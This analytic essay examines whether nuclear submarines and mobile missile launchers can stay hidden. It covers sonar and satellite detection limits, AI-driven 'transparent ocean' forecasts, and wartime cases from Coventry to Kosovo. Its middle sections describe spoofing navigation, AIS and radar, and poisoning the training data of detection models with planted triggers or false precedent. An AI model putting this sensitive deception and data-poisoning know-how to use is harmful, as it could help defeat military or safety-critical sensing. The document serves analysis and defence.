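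Radar satellites can't detect surface waves from a slow, deep submarine, such as one at 5 knots and a depth of 100 meters. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine produces waves 0.1 to 0.2 meters high. A satellite might detect these in its most detailed mode if the operator already knew where to look, but its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans large areas. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect submarines' effects on the sea surface in some conditions, but finds no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines.

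According to a CSIS primer, lasers can penetrate water to depths of up to 200 meters, which would be enough to reach many submarines. But cloud, murky water and the small area each beam covers make them poorly suited to searching an ocean.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional instruments can detect a magnetically quieted missile submarine at a few hundred meters. A superconducting sensor could extend that to a few kilometers, and a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometers. Stefanick puts the present range at about 1,000 meters. The estimates are compatible if Stefanick's assumes a submarine without magnetic quieting, since removing 95% to 99% of its field would cut the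 range to 215–370 meters.

CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* predicts that quantum sensors will change undersea warfare as radar changed the air war over Europe. The comparison seems too optimistic. Natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field are many orders of magnitude stronger than the signals these sensors can measure in a laboratory, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

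### The open ocean, a strait and a harbor mouth

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers, about four-fifths of the world's ocean, and still reach targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They imagine a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometers, much better than any magnetic sensor in service. A drone carrying it at 120 kilometers per hour would sweep 28,800 square kilometers a day, so scanning the whole area daily would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times. It would take 100,000 underwater drones moving a tenth as fast, and watching the whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors.

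Even 10,000 drones would not keep track of the submarines. At 5 knots, a submarine moves more than 200 kilometers between daily scans and may slip into an area that a drone has already searched. Stefanick calculates that a 95% chance of finding a randomly moving submarine takes about three times as long as one complete sweep, and a 99% chance takes more than four times as long. If each drone also raised one false alarm a day, the seeker would have to investigate 10,000 contacts daily to find perhaps ten submarines.

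These numbers apply to American submarines. Russia and China keep many of theirs in "bastions", areas near home that their own ships, aircraft and air defenses protect. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometers, so around 50 of the same drones could scan it daily if nobody shot them down. Submarines in a bastion therefore depend less on its size for protection than on the danger to anyone who searches it.

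A strait is much easier to watch than an ocean. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese study that estimated how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Broadband detection uses the submarine's total noise, while narrowband detection looks for particular tones. The last column gives the minimum number of sensors needed to span the strait, assuming their coverage doesn't overlap.

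| Sonar and method | Range, slow submarine | Range, fast submarine | Sensors to span the strait, slow submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed by a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km | 42–125 |
| Towed by a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km | 21–125 |
| Large seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km | 3–25 |
| Large seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km | 2–5 |

A handful of seabed arrays might therefore cover the strait, though Stefanick warns that jamming or attacks on their cables would weaken them. After detecting a submarine as it passes, the seeker also has to follow it to know where it is a week later.

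Trailing a submarine from port avoids the need to search for it. The Strategist's *Why the US will stay dominant in undersea warfare* explains that geography makes this a particular problem for China. Submarines of its Northern Fleet leave from bases on the Yellow Sea, which South Korea and Japan watch closely, and submarines based on Hainan must first cross fairly shallow water.

The follower still has to stay close without being heard. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually only a poor idea of its distance, so the follower must maneuver to work out where the submarine is. Stefanick concludes that this becomes unreliable if the follower can't move faster than its target while staying quiet. Underwater drones generally lack the endurance, and several drones working together would have to exchange messages that might expose them.

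A missile submarine's own side can hunt an enemy submarine that is trying to follow it. Suppose that side's sensors would take ten days on average to find the enemy submarine, and the enemy would take 20 days on average to find the missile submarine. The enemy submarine then has a two-thirds chance of being found first. With four times as many sensors hunting it, that chance rises to 89%. The missile submarine can also lead a follower past friendly sensors whose positions it knows.

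*Can Russian strategic submarines survive at sea?* (1994) found it implausible that American submarines could secretly trail Russian ones day after day in Russia's protected waters, provided Russia used advanced quieting and maintained its submarines properly. Later Russian submarines are even quieter, but maintenance still matters.

Decoys could make a bastion even more confusing. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can travel about 1,400 kilometers and imitate a submarine, though its actual performance is unknown. Stefanick thinks a looped recording of a real submarine might be convincing enough, because shallow water removes many of the high frequencies that would expose a fake. However, a machine-learning system might detect the repetition.

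### Will AI make the oceans transparent?

Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that nuclear arsenals, including submarines, are becoming harder to protect. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied that this argument had no valid technical basis for American submarines. Lieber and Press had cited Cold War successes in tracking Soviet submarines and assumed that further progress would help the searcher again. Snyder and Pelopidas objected that this took the conclusion for granted and ignored physical limits. They wanted an estimate of the maximum range at which a searcher could detect an American missile submarine.

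A 1980s estimate put the noise from Ohio-class submarines at 90 to 110 decibels. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power, so sound at the top of that range is 100 times as powerful as sound at the bottom. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sensor could hear the louder submarine from ten times as far away and cover 100 times the area. Public information therefore leaves the number of sensors a searcher would need very uncertain.

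Lieber and Press set out their defense most clearly in a March 2018 exchange with another physicist, Saperstein, who had made a similar objection. They answered that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, so submarines were not inherently safe. They added that new American submarines would have to evade sensors that Russia and China might develop over the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russian and Chinese submarines faced an even harder task. They also agreed with two other critics that countermeasures could work, and concluded that rich countries would protect their forces more easily than poor countries would.

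Snyder and Pelopidas make the stronger case about American submarines, because evidence that the United States could follow noisy Soviet submarines does little to show that anyone can follow quiet American ones. Lieber and Press's case is stronger for navies whose submarines are louder or have to leave through monitored waters. Even against those navies, Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it once had over the Soviet Union.

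Later forecasts differ widely. The Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?*, as described in Subsim's *Will all submarines, even nuclear ones, be obsolete and 'visible' by 2040?*, judged it likely or very likely that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s. In a September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, the engineer David Stupples suggested this might happen as early as the 2030s, with AI combining data from ships, aircraft and drones to locate submarines in real time. Asia Times reported a Chinese claim that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, along with British analysts' doubts about the sensors and signature data this would require. If ten submarines each had an independent 5% chance of survival, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived, and a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles.

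The most recent detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), is more skeptical. Sanchez examined the technologies that such forecasts usually rely on and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". An earlier summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't solve the problems that limit detection today, and that lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

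That forecast depends partly on algorithms in the unclassified literature, which may be a poor guide to what navies have now or will have in ten years. But even a large improvement would leave the open ocean very hard to search. If AI allowed sonar to detect sounds ten times fainter, and sound spread evenly, the range would roughly triple and each sensor would cover ten times the area. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometers would then reach about 16, and the number needed to watch the whole American patrol area would fall from nearly 4 million to nearly 400,000. In the Miyako Strait, the number would fall from 25 to eight.

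AI could also help by fusing nearly raw data from many sensors, but slow communication links make that difficult underwater. Stefanick adds that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. A hider can raise that density with decoys and noise. The hider can also use better AI to detect approaching submarines. Stefanick expects this to help defenders sooner, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast.

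Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has the ambition to challenge American submarines with such technology, "though not yet the capacity". Horowitz also warned that China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea systems over the next 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. Such systems would probably threaten attack submarines near China long before they threatened missile submarines in the open ocean. Attack submarines have to enter waters where China can place sensors, while missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometers away.

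## Spoofed signals and corrupted data

Spoofing puts false data into the seeker's system, whereas quiet submarines and camouflaged launchers give its sensors less to detect but leave what they record true. Because a fused system draws on many sources, the hider has many places to insert false data, but the seeker also has more data to check them against.

### Where false data can enter

| Entry point | Access the hider needs | Likely error |
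|---|---|---|
| The signal reaching a sensor | A transmitter within the sensor's view, and knowledge of the signal it expects | A false object, or a real one in the wrong place |
| The link from the sensor to the fusion software | Entry to the network or ground station, usually past encryption | Added, altered or missing reports |
| Open sources, such as ship-tracking sites | A radio or an internet connection | False traffic, or real traffic under a false identity |
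| Training data | Control over stored examples, or over what the seeker observes for years | A model that ignores or mislabels something |
| Other analysts' reports | One false story that several analysts repeat | Too much confidence in a single report |

The easiest data to falsify is usually the data the seeker trusts least. Anyone with a suitable radio can broadcast the position of a nonexistent ship, but no sensible commander would fire a missile on that evidence alone. Breaking into an encrypted military network is far harder, but a hider who managed it could delete real launchers from the seeker's map.

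The best-known story of an attack on the link, still unconfirmed, dates from September 2007, when Israeli aircraft got past Syria's air defenses and destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor. Press reports soon claimed that Israel had entered the air-defense network and fed it false data, or taken control of its sensors. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018, but no public evidence confirms that it entered the network, and ordinary jamming could also explain why the defenses failed.

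### False positions and phantom ships

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A false signal that arrives slightly late makes a satellite seem farther away than it is. The spoofer needs a transmitter in the receiver's line of sight, but it doesn't have to be powerful, because the real signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to imitate than most civilian ones. A drone with a false position may still photograph a launcher clearly, but it will mark the launcher in the wrong place, and the fusion software may count one launcher as two.

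Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reported in November that interference in the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Harding describes jamming, which crews usually notice because they lose their position. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver still shows a position that looks normal.

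Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers can't verify who sent a broadcast, so it is easy to fake. In November 2026, tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan apparently sailing past a US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) noted that the ship had no track record. According to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), the tracking company TankerTrackers declared the signal false within hours, and satellite images showed no such ship.

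Several tracking sites displayed the phantom tanker, so someone who checked three of them might have counted three confirmations of one false signal. Intelligence reports can also share a single source. Suppose a false signal has a likelihood ratio of ten, and three agencies each report it without naming the source. An analyst who treats the reports as independent will multiply the three ratios and get 1,000. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, the analyst will put them at 1 to 10, when they should be 1 to 1,000.

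Open data can also mislead because it is incomplete. In September 2026, JMIC (2026), a naval information center for merchant shipping, reported that independent tracking showed only "single-digit numbers" of ships passing through Hormuz in both directions, while US naval data showed about 30 a day. The independent data therefore missed at least 70% of the traffic if the single digit was a daily total, and at least 40% if it applied to each direction. Many ships had probably switched off AIS for fear of attack. Some ships that did broadcast used false identities. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), which the British maritime security office UKMTO compiled from AIS data, listed five ships under false flags in August.

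Missile launchers do not broadcast AIS, but the seeker uses open data to identify ordinary traffic. A false record that accounts for an odd-looking ship or truck might lead the seeker not to look at it again.

### False echoes and forged images

Radar measures distance from the delay of an echo, so a device that records a radar pulse and sends back a late copy creates a false object farther away. The device must be in the radar's beam, and its copy must match the pulse. SAR is harder to deceive because the satellite combines thousands of echoes as it moves, and the false echoes must change in delay and frequency as a real object's would. Otherwise the false object appears blurred or in the wrong place.

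*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driverless vehicles, cites experiments in which false radio signals made car radars detect phantom obstacles or miss real vehicles. Nobody has published a comparable test against a military radar satellite.

A military seeker receives images from its own satellites over encrypted links, so to forge one, the hider would have to break into the link or the ground station. Commercial images that reach the seeker through the internet are easier to replace. In a 2021 experiment, the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to make satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, look like Seattle or Beijing. They also showed that software could detect many such fakes from their colors and textures.

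A forged image will conflict with the next genuine photograph of the same place. Forged images are therefore poorly suited to hiding a launcher for months, but a false picture of a full garrison might conceal the troops' departure for the few hours that matter.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model later makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) explains that an attacker can break into the stored data or trick developers into downloading a bad example. A few altered examples may be enough to make the model react to a particular trigger, which need not make sense to a person inspecting the data. In one experiment that Khan and colleagues cite, an ordinary traffic cone triggered errors in lane-detection software trained on poisoned data.

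A hider could try to plant a similar trigger, such as a roof marking that makes the software label a launcher as a freight truck. But images of foreign launchers are scarce and usually secret, so the hider would need a spy or a break-in to tamper with them. Public datasets are easier to tamper with, and developers often use them as a starting point.

Lohn also describes creating false precedent, a method that requires no break-in. An attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles the malware. The antivirus program learns that such code is safe and later lets the malware through. A missile force could do the same by driving its launchers into a forest every month and bringing them back. Software that has learned this routine may not raise an alarm on the day the launchers stay there.

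Every observation in that example is accurate, so checking the data for tampering would find nothing. The drawback is that the seeker also learns from regular exercises which roads and forests the launchers use.

### What driverless vehicles reveal about fusion

Most public experiments on deceiving fused systems use driverless-car technology, because researchers can buy the sensors and download the software. These cars combine cameras with radar or laser-based lidar.

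A false object generally has to appear in each sensor's data at the same place and time to deceive a fused system. Khan and colleagues tested this by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding matching points to the lidar data. The software detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car farther away. But the test was a simulation, and the team used PointPillars, a detector designed for lidar alone. Unless they modified it to use the image, the lidar points may have produced the result by themselves.

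False data in a single sensor can have very different effects depending on the sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated attacks on five fusion models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. Each attack targeted either the camera or the radar.

| Simulated attack | Fall in object-detection score | Rise in average distance error |
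|---|---|---|
| False radar points equal to 50% of the real ones | 2–7% | 1.5–2.5% |
| 70% of radar points removed | about 3% | 2–4% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4–8% | 13–21% |
| Strong vertical blur in the camera image | 25% | 116–412% |

The radar attacks did little harm because these models depend mainly on the camera. The object detectors typically find objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match, so they discard most false points without detecting an attack. The simulated false points were also fairly weak because they were designed to reduce overall performance, not to create a particular false vehicle. A system that relies mainly on radar might be much easier to deceive with false echoes.

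Fusion can also create errors. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that simulated objects on car roofs, with shapes and colors consistent across camera and lidar data, could hide the cars from a fused detector. Adding the camera made the detector more vulnerable than lidar alone. The objects could also cause false detections far from the car, because the software sometimes attached image features to the wrong lidar points. Training on attacked examples largely prevented the missed cars but did much less to stop the distant false detections.

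Attacks of this kind remain little studied. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies they reviewed examined attacks on fused systems, and only a few of those seven involved deceiving several sensors at once. Just 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Many of the others recommended fusion as a defense against attacks on a single sensor without testing whether it worked.

### From the road to orbit

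These results apply imperfectly to satellites, partly because satellites observe an object at different times. Khan and colleagues assume an attacker 10 to 100 meters from the car who can synchronize the false camera and lidar signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car traveling at 20 meters per second moves only one meter in 50 milliseconds, so a larger mismatch between the sensors would look suspicious. Two satellites may photograph the same area half an hour apart, long enough for a launcher to drive many kilometers. The hider's task is therefore easier, because a false launcher doesn't have to appear in the same place twice.

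Spoofing a satellite is physically harder, because the false signal has to reach a fast-moving target hundreds of kilometers away, and several satellites may observe the object from different angles. But unlike an attacker on a public road, the hider controls the ground below and knows many of the satellites' orbits, so it can install equipment in advance.

A driverless car can usually rely on its camera, but a search for launchers from space depends on radar at night and under cloud. The small effect of radar ghosts on cars therefore does not show that they would have little effect on such a search. However, the searchers can consult older images and human analysts, while a car has to react within a fraction of a second.

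### Catching a false source

The simplest defense is to check whether the sources agree. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built a system that does this for a robot boat near Plymouth, England. It combines AIS, radar and camera data, and raises or lowers its confidence in each ship depending on whether the positions match. The team added false AIS and radar contacts to the boat's data, for which the ideal confidence was zero, and compared the system with the same detection models without cross-checks.

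| False contacts in the scene | Average confidence without cross-checks | Average confidence with cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 0% |
| Three | 80% | 69% |
| Five | 78% | 64% |

The team emphasizes that cross-checks helped in every case. The checks worked perfectly against one false contact, but three false contacts defeated most of that protection. A likely reason is that false AIS and radar contacts could confirm each other, while a lone false contact had nothing to confirm it.

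Walter and colleagues had found that a false AIS message could fool a basic fusion system if it was placed over a real buoy that both radar and camera could see. They therefore added a size check, since a buoy has a much smaller radar echo than the oil tanker reported in the message. A hider could respond with a larger object, but that would cost more and be harder to move. The checks also nearly tripled the processing time, from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, which hardly matters for a boat but could for a system that examines millions of vehicles.

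Disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both with a prediction based on earlier data, though they did not test this. A trusted third source can also resolve the disagreement. For a seeker, this might be a satellite with an encrypted link or a continuous record of a launcher's movements since it left its garrison.

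The seeker can also expose a false source by changing its own movement. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, simulated a drone with false satellite-navigation and lidar data. The errors were too small to trigger a standard detector, even as the drone drifted off course. The drone then made slight maneuvers that the attacker could not predict. Genuine data would have reflected these maneuvers, but the false data still followed the attacker's prediction. The test exposed the weaker of two attacks within 4.6 seconds and the stronger one within 1.4 seconds.

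That method needs some data that the attacker can't change. Tian and colleagues assumed that the drone's motion sensors and barometer were trustworthy. A radar satellite can use the same principle by varying its pulses unpredictably, so that a copy of an earlier pulse no longer matches. A seeker might also stage a military exercise to see whether supposed launchers react as real ones would, but in a nuclear crisis the exercise could start a war.

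Human review is the last check. The system by Walter and colleagues keeps suspicious contacts and shows its lower confidence in them to a remote operator, who can investigate. Lohn also recommends backup components and human oversight, because defenses built into the models tend to fail against skilled attackers. But reviewers need access to the original data, since a fused map may not show that everything on it came from one doubtful feed. They also need time. Exposing the phantom tanker took hours, and a launcher could leave its garrison and disappear in less than that.

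### The cost of distrust

A seeker that discards suspicious data will also discard some true data. In the earlier example, 81 of 100 launchers passed both sensors. If a consistency check wrongly rejects 10% of them, about 73 remain. Even if the seeker had found all 100 launchers, a check with a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one would leave at most a 37% chance of keeping them all.

The check is most likely to reject launchers that are already well hidden. Walter and colleagues note that an AIS contact without a matching radar echo could be a spoof or a stealthy ship. Similarly, a launcher under a radar-absorbing net may appear in a photograph but not on radar, and a forged photograph would produce the same mismatch. Concealment and spoofing therefore reinforce each other, because the threat of false data gives the seeker a reason to dismiss a genuine sighting.

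The alternative is to keep the data but give them less weight. Suppose a data feed makes no errors, but there is a 1% chance that the hider controls it and is using it to report a nonexistent launcher. The combined likelihood ratio of its reports can't exceed 100, however many arrive, because one break-in could explain them all. If the odds that a truck is a launcher start at 1 to 10,000, the feed can raise them only to 1 to 100. A second feed with the same risk could raise them to even, but only if a single break-in could not have given the hider control of both.

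The hider can benefit from this doubt without breaking into any system. Even a spoof that the seeker detects may help, because the seeker then has to ask how many other false reports it missed, and it may stop relying on a source that was usually right. A seeker that only wants to know roughly where the launchers are can do without that source, but one planning to destroy nearly all of them needs its reports.

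## What earlier contests between hiding and detection show

Most experiments on deception test one attack against a system that doesn't change. In a war both sides keep adapting, so the outcome depends on how quickly each can respond to the other and on who is ahead when it matters. Several contests since 1940 are well enough documented to show this. The hider didn't always win, and none of these contests was an attempt to destroy a nuclear force.

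### Decoy fires and metal foil

On November 14, 1940, German bombers destroyed the center of Coventry, England. The leading aircraft followed radio beams and dropped incendiary bombs, and most of the crews behind them aimed at the fires. Britain responded with decoy fires in open country a few miles outside its cities. Ground crews lit them soon after the first incendiaries fell, while firefighters tried to put out the real fires. The first decoys burned near Bristol on December 2.

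More than 200 of these sites, called Starfish, eventually protected British towns. By one later estimate, decoys of all kinds drew about 5% of the bombs aimed at Britain. That is modest protection for a city, but if decoys drew off 5% of an attack on 100 missile launchers, the five surviving launchers might be enough to deter the attack. However, Starfish had an easier task than a decoy launcher, because a bomber crew at night had only a few minutes to tell two glows on the ground apart by eye.

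In the Second World War, Britain used strips of metal foil to confuse German radar. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half as long as the wave. The German Würzburg radars, which guided guns and night fighters, used waves of about 53 centimeters, so the British cut strips about 27 centimeters long. A falling bundle of them produced an echo like a bomber's. British scientists had shown that the strips worked by 1942, but the Royal Air Force held them back for more than a year in case Germany copied them. Germany had also invented foil strips and was keeping them secret in case Britain copied them.

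The British first dropped foil over Hamburg on July 24, 1943, and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. They had lost about 6% of their bombers in earlier raids on the city. On August 23 they lost 56 of 727 bombers over Berlin, nearly 8%. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight, so the comparison isn't exact, but German tactics had also changed by then. Fighters now looked for bombers by eye above the burning target, and controllers broadcast the position of the whole bomber stream instead of steering each fighter by radar.

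Germany's more lasting answer was the SN-2, an airborne radar with a wavelength of more than three meters, which barely picked up the short foil strips. It spread through the night-fighter force from the autumn of 1943. On March 30, 1944, Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg. The British learned the radar's wavelength only in July 1944, when a German crew landed an SN-2 fighter in England by mistake. Within about two weeks, British bombers were dropping longer foil.

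Most of that roughly nine-month delay went into finding out what had changed, and very little into the fix. Machine learning speeds up the fix, since engineers can retrain a classifier in days, but they still have to discover what the classifier is missing.

Lin cites radar as one example of a pattern in which forces that become easier to detect acquire countermeasures. Foil fits that pattern, but the side using radar recovered within weeks and was well ahead by the following spring. The bombers' advantage was greatest on the first night, which is encouraging for a force that keeps a countermeasure in reserve and needs it to work only once.

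### The submarines that America could hear

In the 1950s, the United States began laying chains of seabed microphones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). The first large class of Soviet nuclear-powered missile submarines, which NATO called Yankee, carried missiles with a range of about 2,400 kilometers, so from the late 1960s the submarines had to pass the microphones and patrol off the American coast. SOSUS could detect their loud machinery at great distances. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed a Yankee for more than six weeks, apparently without the Soviet crew noticing.

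In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015) argue that the United States made a large and successful effort to find Soviet nuclear forces. They conclude that forces built to survive a first strike have been much more vulnerable than most analysts accept. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, traces their history from early spying and radio interception, through SOSUS and microphones towed by ships, to the satellites and drones that the United States later used to map and track mobile missiles. Ross admires the research but notes that its key passages often rely on words such as "suggestive", "likely" and "could have". Long and Green also ask readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones.

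The Soviet response is good evidence that the United States could easily hear Soviet submarines. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling secrets to Moscow in the late 1960s, and Soviet leaders apparently learned from him how exposed their submarines were. From 1973, Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, so they no longer had to pass American underwater microphones. Longer-range missiles would have been attractive anyway, but the Soviet Union also spent heavily on making its submarines quieter. Its Victor III attack submarines of the late 1970s were much harder to hear, and the Akula class, which entered service in 1984, was nearly as quiet as the American submarines of the time.

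The Soviet submarine case is the strongest historical evidence against the hider. The submarines had been exposed for years, and the Soviet Union seems to have needed a spy to learn how badly. Making them quieter then took more than 15 years. A nuclear state today could also be exposed without knowing it.

Even so, the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union by trailing its submarines. If it was trailing ten, and each trail had an independent 90% chance of holding at the moment of attack, all ten would hold only about 35% of the time. The Soviet Union also had well over 1,000 land-based missiles. A country that relied on ten noisy submarines alone would have been in much greater danger. The Soviet Union did not have quiet submarines until the Cold War was almost over.

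There is less evidence about mobile missiles. Soviet road-mobile intercontinental missiles entered service only in 1985, and no public record shows American forces following them for long periods, as they did submarines. Lieber and Press mapped how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but they admit in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*, that the results don't carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

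### The great Scud hunt

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired 86 modified Scud ballistic missiles, 40 at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, while aircraft from an American-led coalition tried to destroy the launchers. The coalition had good conditions for the search because it controlled the sky, much of the search area was open desert, and American satellites could detect the heat of a launch.

After the Gulf War, the US Air Force commissioned an independent Gulf War Air Power Survey. In its summary, excerpted on Frontline's *weapons* page, Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen (1993) wrote that aircrews had reported destroying about 80 mobile Scud launchers and special forces about 20 more. Keaney and Cohen could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, perhaps all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors.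 United Nations inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

Iraq had prepared well to hide its mobile missiles. It invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and by the end of that month it had moved much, perhaps most, of its mobile missile force out of its central bases. American planners hoped to stop the missiles by bombing Iraq's fixed launch sites on the first night, but Iraq never used those sites, so they were in effect decoys. Missile crews had also shortened their setup time, and before firing they communicated by cable and messenger instead of radio. They scattered decoys around the launch areas. The crude ones were trucks carrying large pipes, but the best were realistic enough that inspectors could not tell them from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

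Firing a missile revealed the launcher's position, but pilots could rarely use the information. They saw 42 launches from the air and found a target to attack in only eight cases. More than 80% of the launches took place at night. A launcher could also drive five miles in ten minutes, so a pilot who arrived ten minutes after a launch had 78 square miles to search.

If inspectors would have recognized a destroyed launcher, zero kills in 42 sightings makes it unlikely (at the usual 95% confidence level) that the chance of a kill per sighting was above about 7%. For the eight attacks, the same calculation allows a chance of up to 31% per attack. The record is therefore good evidence of how hard it was to find a launcher, but much weaker evidence of whether pilots could hit one they had found.

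Confirmed kills do not fully measure the hunt's effect, however. The US Department of Defense (1996) reports that Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day after that, and attributes the drop to the hunt. *Certain Victory*, the US Army's official history by Robert Scales, reports that launches from Iraq's western desert fell from 29 in the first 20 days to 11 in the next 22. American special forces began operating there on February 7, as the second period started. One ground team spotted a convoy at night, measured its position with a laser range finder and guided in aircraft that destroyed it.

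The timing in the west fits the claim that ground teams helped. But the larger nationwide drop in launches came around January 27, before those teams arrived, and Iraq may also have been saving missiles. Over the whole war, Iraq's weekly launch rate was about 35% lower than in 1988, when it was firing at Iranian cities and nobody was hunting its launchers with comparable force.

*Certain Victory* reports that by January 24 the coalition had diverted 40% of its air sorties to hunting Scuds, and that the hunt lengthened the air campaign by more than a week. The 40% can only describe a brief peak, because about 2,500 sorties went to the Scud hunt in the whole war, compared with more than 40,000 strikes on all targets.

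Who won depends on what each side needed. Iraq failed to provoke Israel into joining the war, partly because the coalition was visibly hunting the launchers. But Iraq was still firing on February 25, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, even one launch a day would have been catastrophic.

An attacker with nuclear weapons would also have had an easier task than the pilots, because it would not need to see the launcher. If each warhead wrecked any launcher within four kilometers, about seven warheads would cover the 78 square miles in which a launcher could be after ten minutes. If the warheads took 30 minutes to arrive, the area would be nine times as large, and covering it would take more than 40. A nuclear attacker could therefore do more with the same information than the failure of conventional bombing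 in 1991 suggests, but it would need that information before the launchers fired.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles in villages and woods and set out decoys. A NATO pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalls flying above 10,000 feet to avoid antiaircraft fire and seeing more decoys as the war went on. The troops also drove civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking.

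NATO's count of its successes shrank several times. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* includes the Pentagon's first figures and the much lower ones that Newsweek took from an Air Force document. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, gives NATO's revised assessment for tanks and armored carriers.

| Equipment | Pentagon's first figures, destroyed | NATO's assessment in September 1999, struck | Wrecks found in Kosovo |
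|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 26, of which 14 were tanks |
| Armored personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 12 (NATO) or 18 (Newsweek) |
| Artillery and mortars | Up to 450 | 389 | 20 (Newsweek) |

The Independent reported how NATO reached the figure of 93. Pilots had claimed 181 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits based on several sources. They classified 19 claims as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. About one in seven claims was correct if only the wrecks are counted, or about half if the other 67 accepted hits are included.

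NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that armies clear damaged equipment from the battlefield to repair it or use it for parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* adds that Newsweek had relied on a working draft by a team that looked only at equipment still in Kosovo. A critical letter in the same magazine replied that the investigators could make a case for only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes they had first logged as repeated hits on the same targets.

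The lower figures are probably closer to the number destroyed. A team of weapons specialists found no drag marks where vehicles should have been, and Yugoslavia had few transporters that could move a wrecked tank. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks in January 1999 and 1,016 in January 2000. That drop of nine can't be an exact count of its losses, since investigators found 14 destroyed tanks, but it is hard to reconcile with the loss of 93. Many of the 67 may have been vehicles that NATO damaged and Yugoslav troops repaired.

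Decoys explain little of the gap. Only nine of the 181 claims (5%) were confirmed decoys, though some of the 60 unconfirmed ones may have been decoys that left no trace. Duplicate reports were twice as common as confirmed decoys. An attacker's own record-keeping errors can therefore produce more false successes than enemy deception does. In a disarming strike, the attacker could count one destroyed launcher twice and never attack another.

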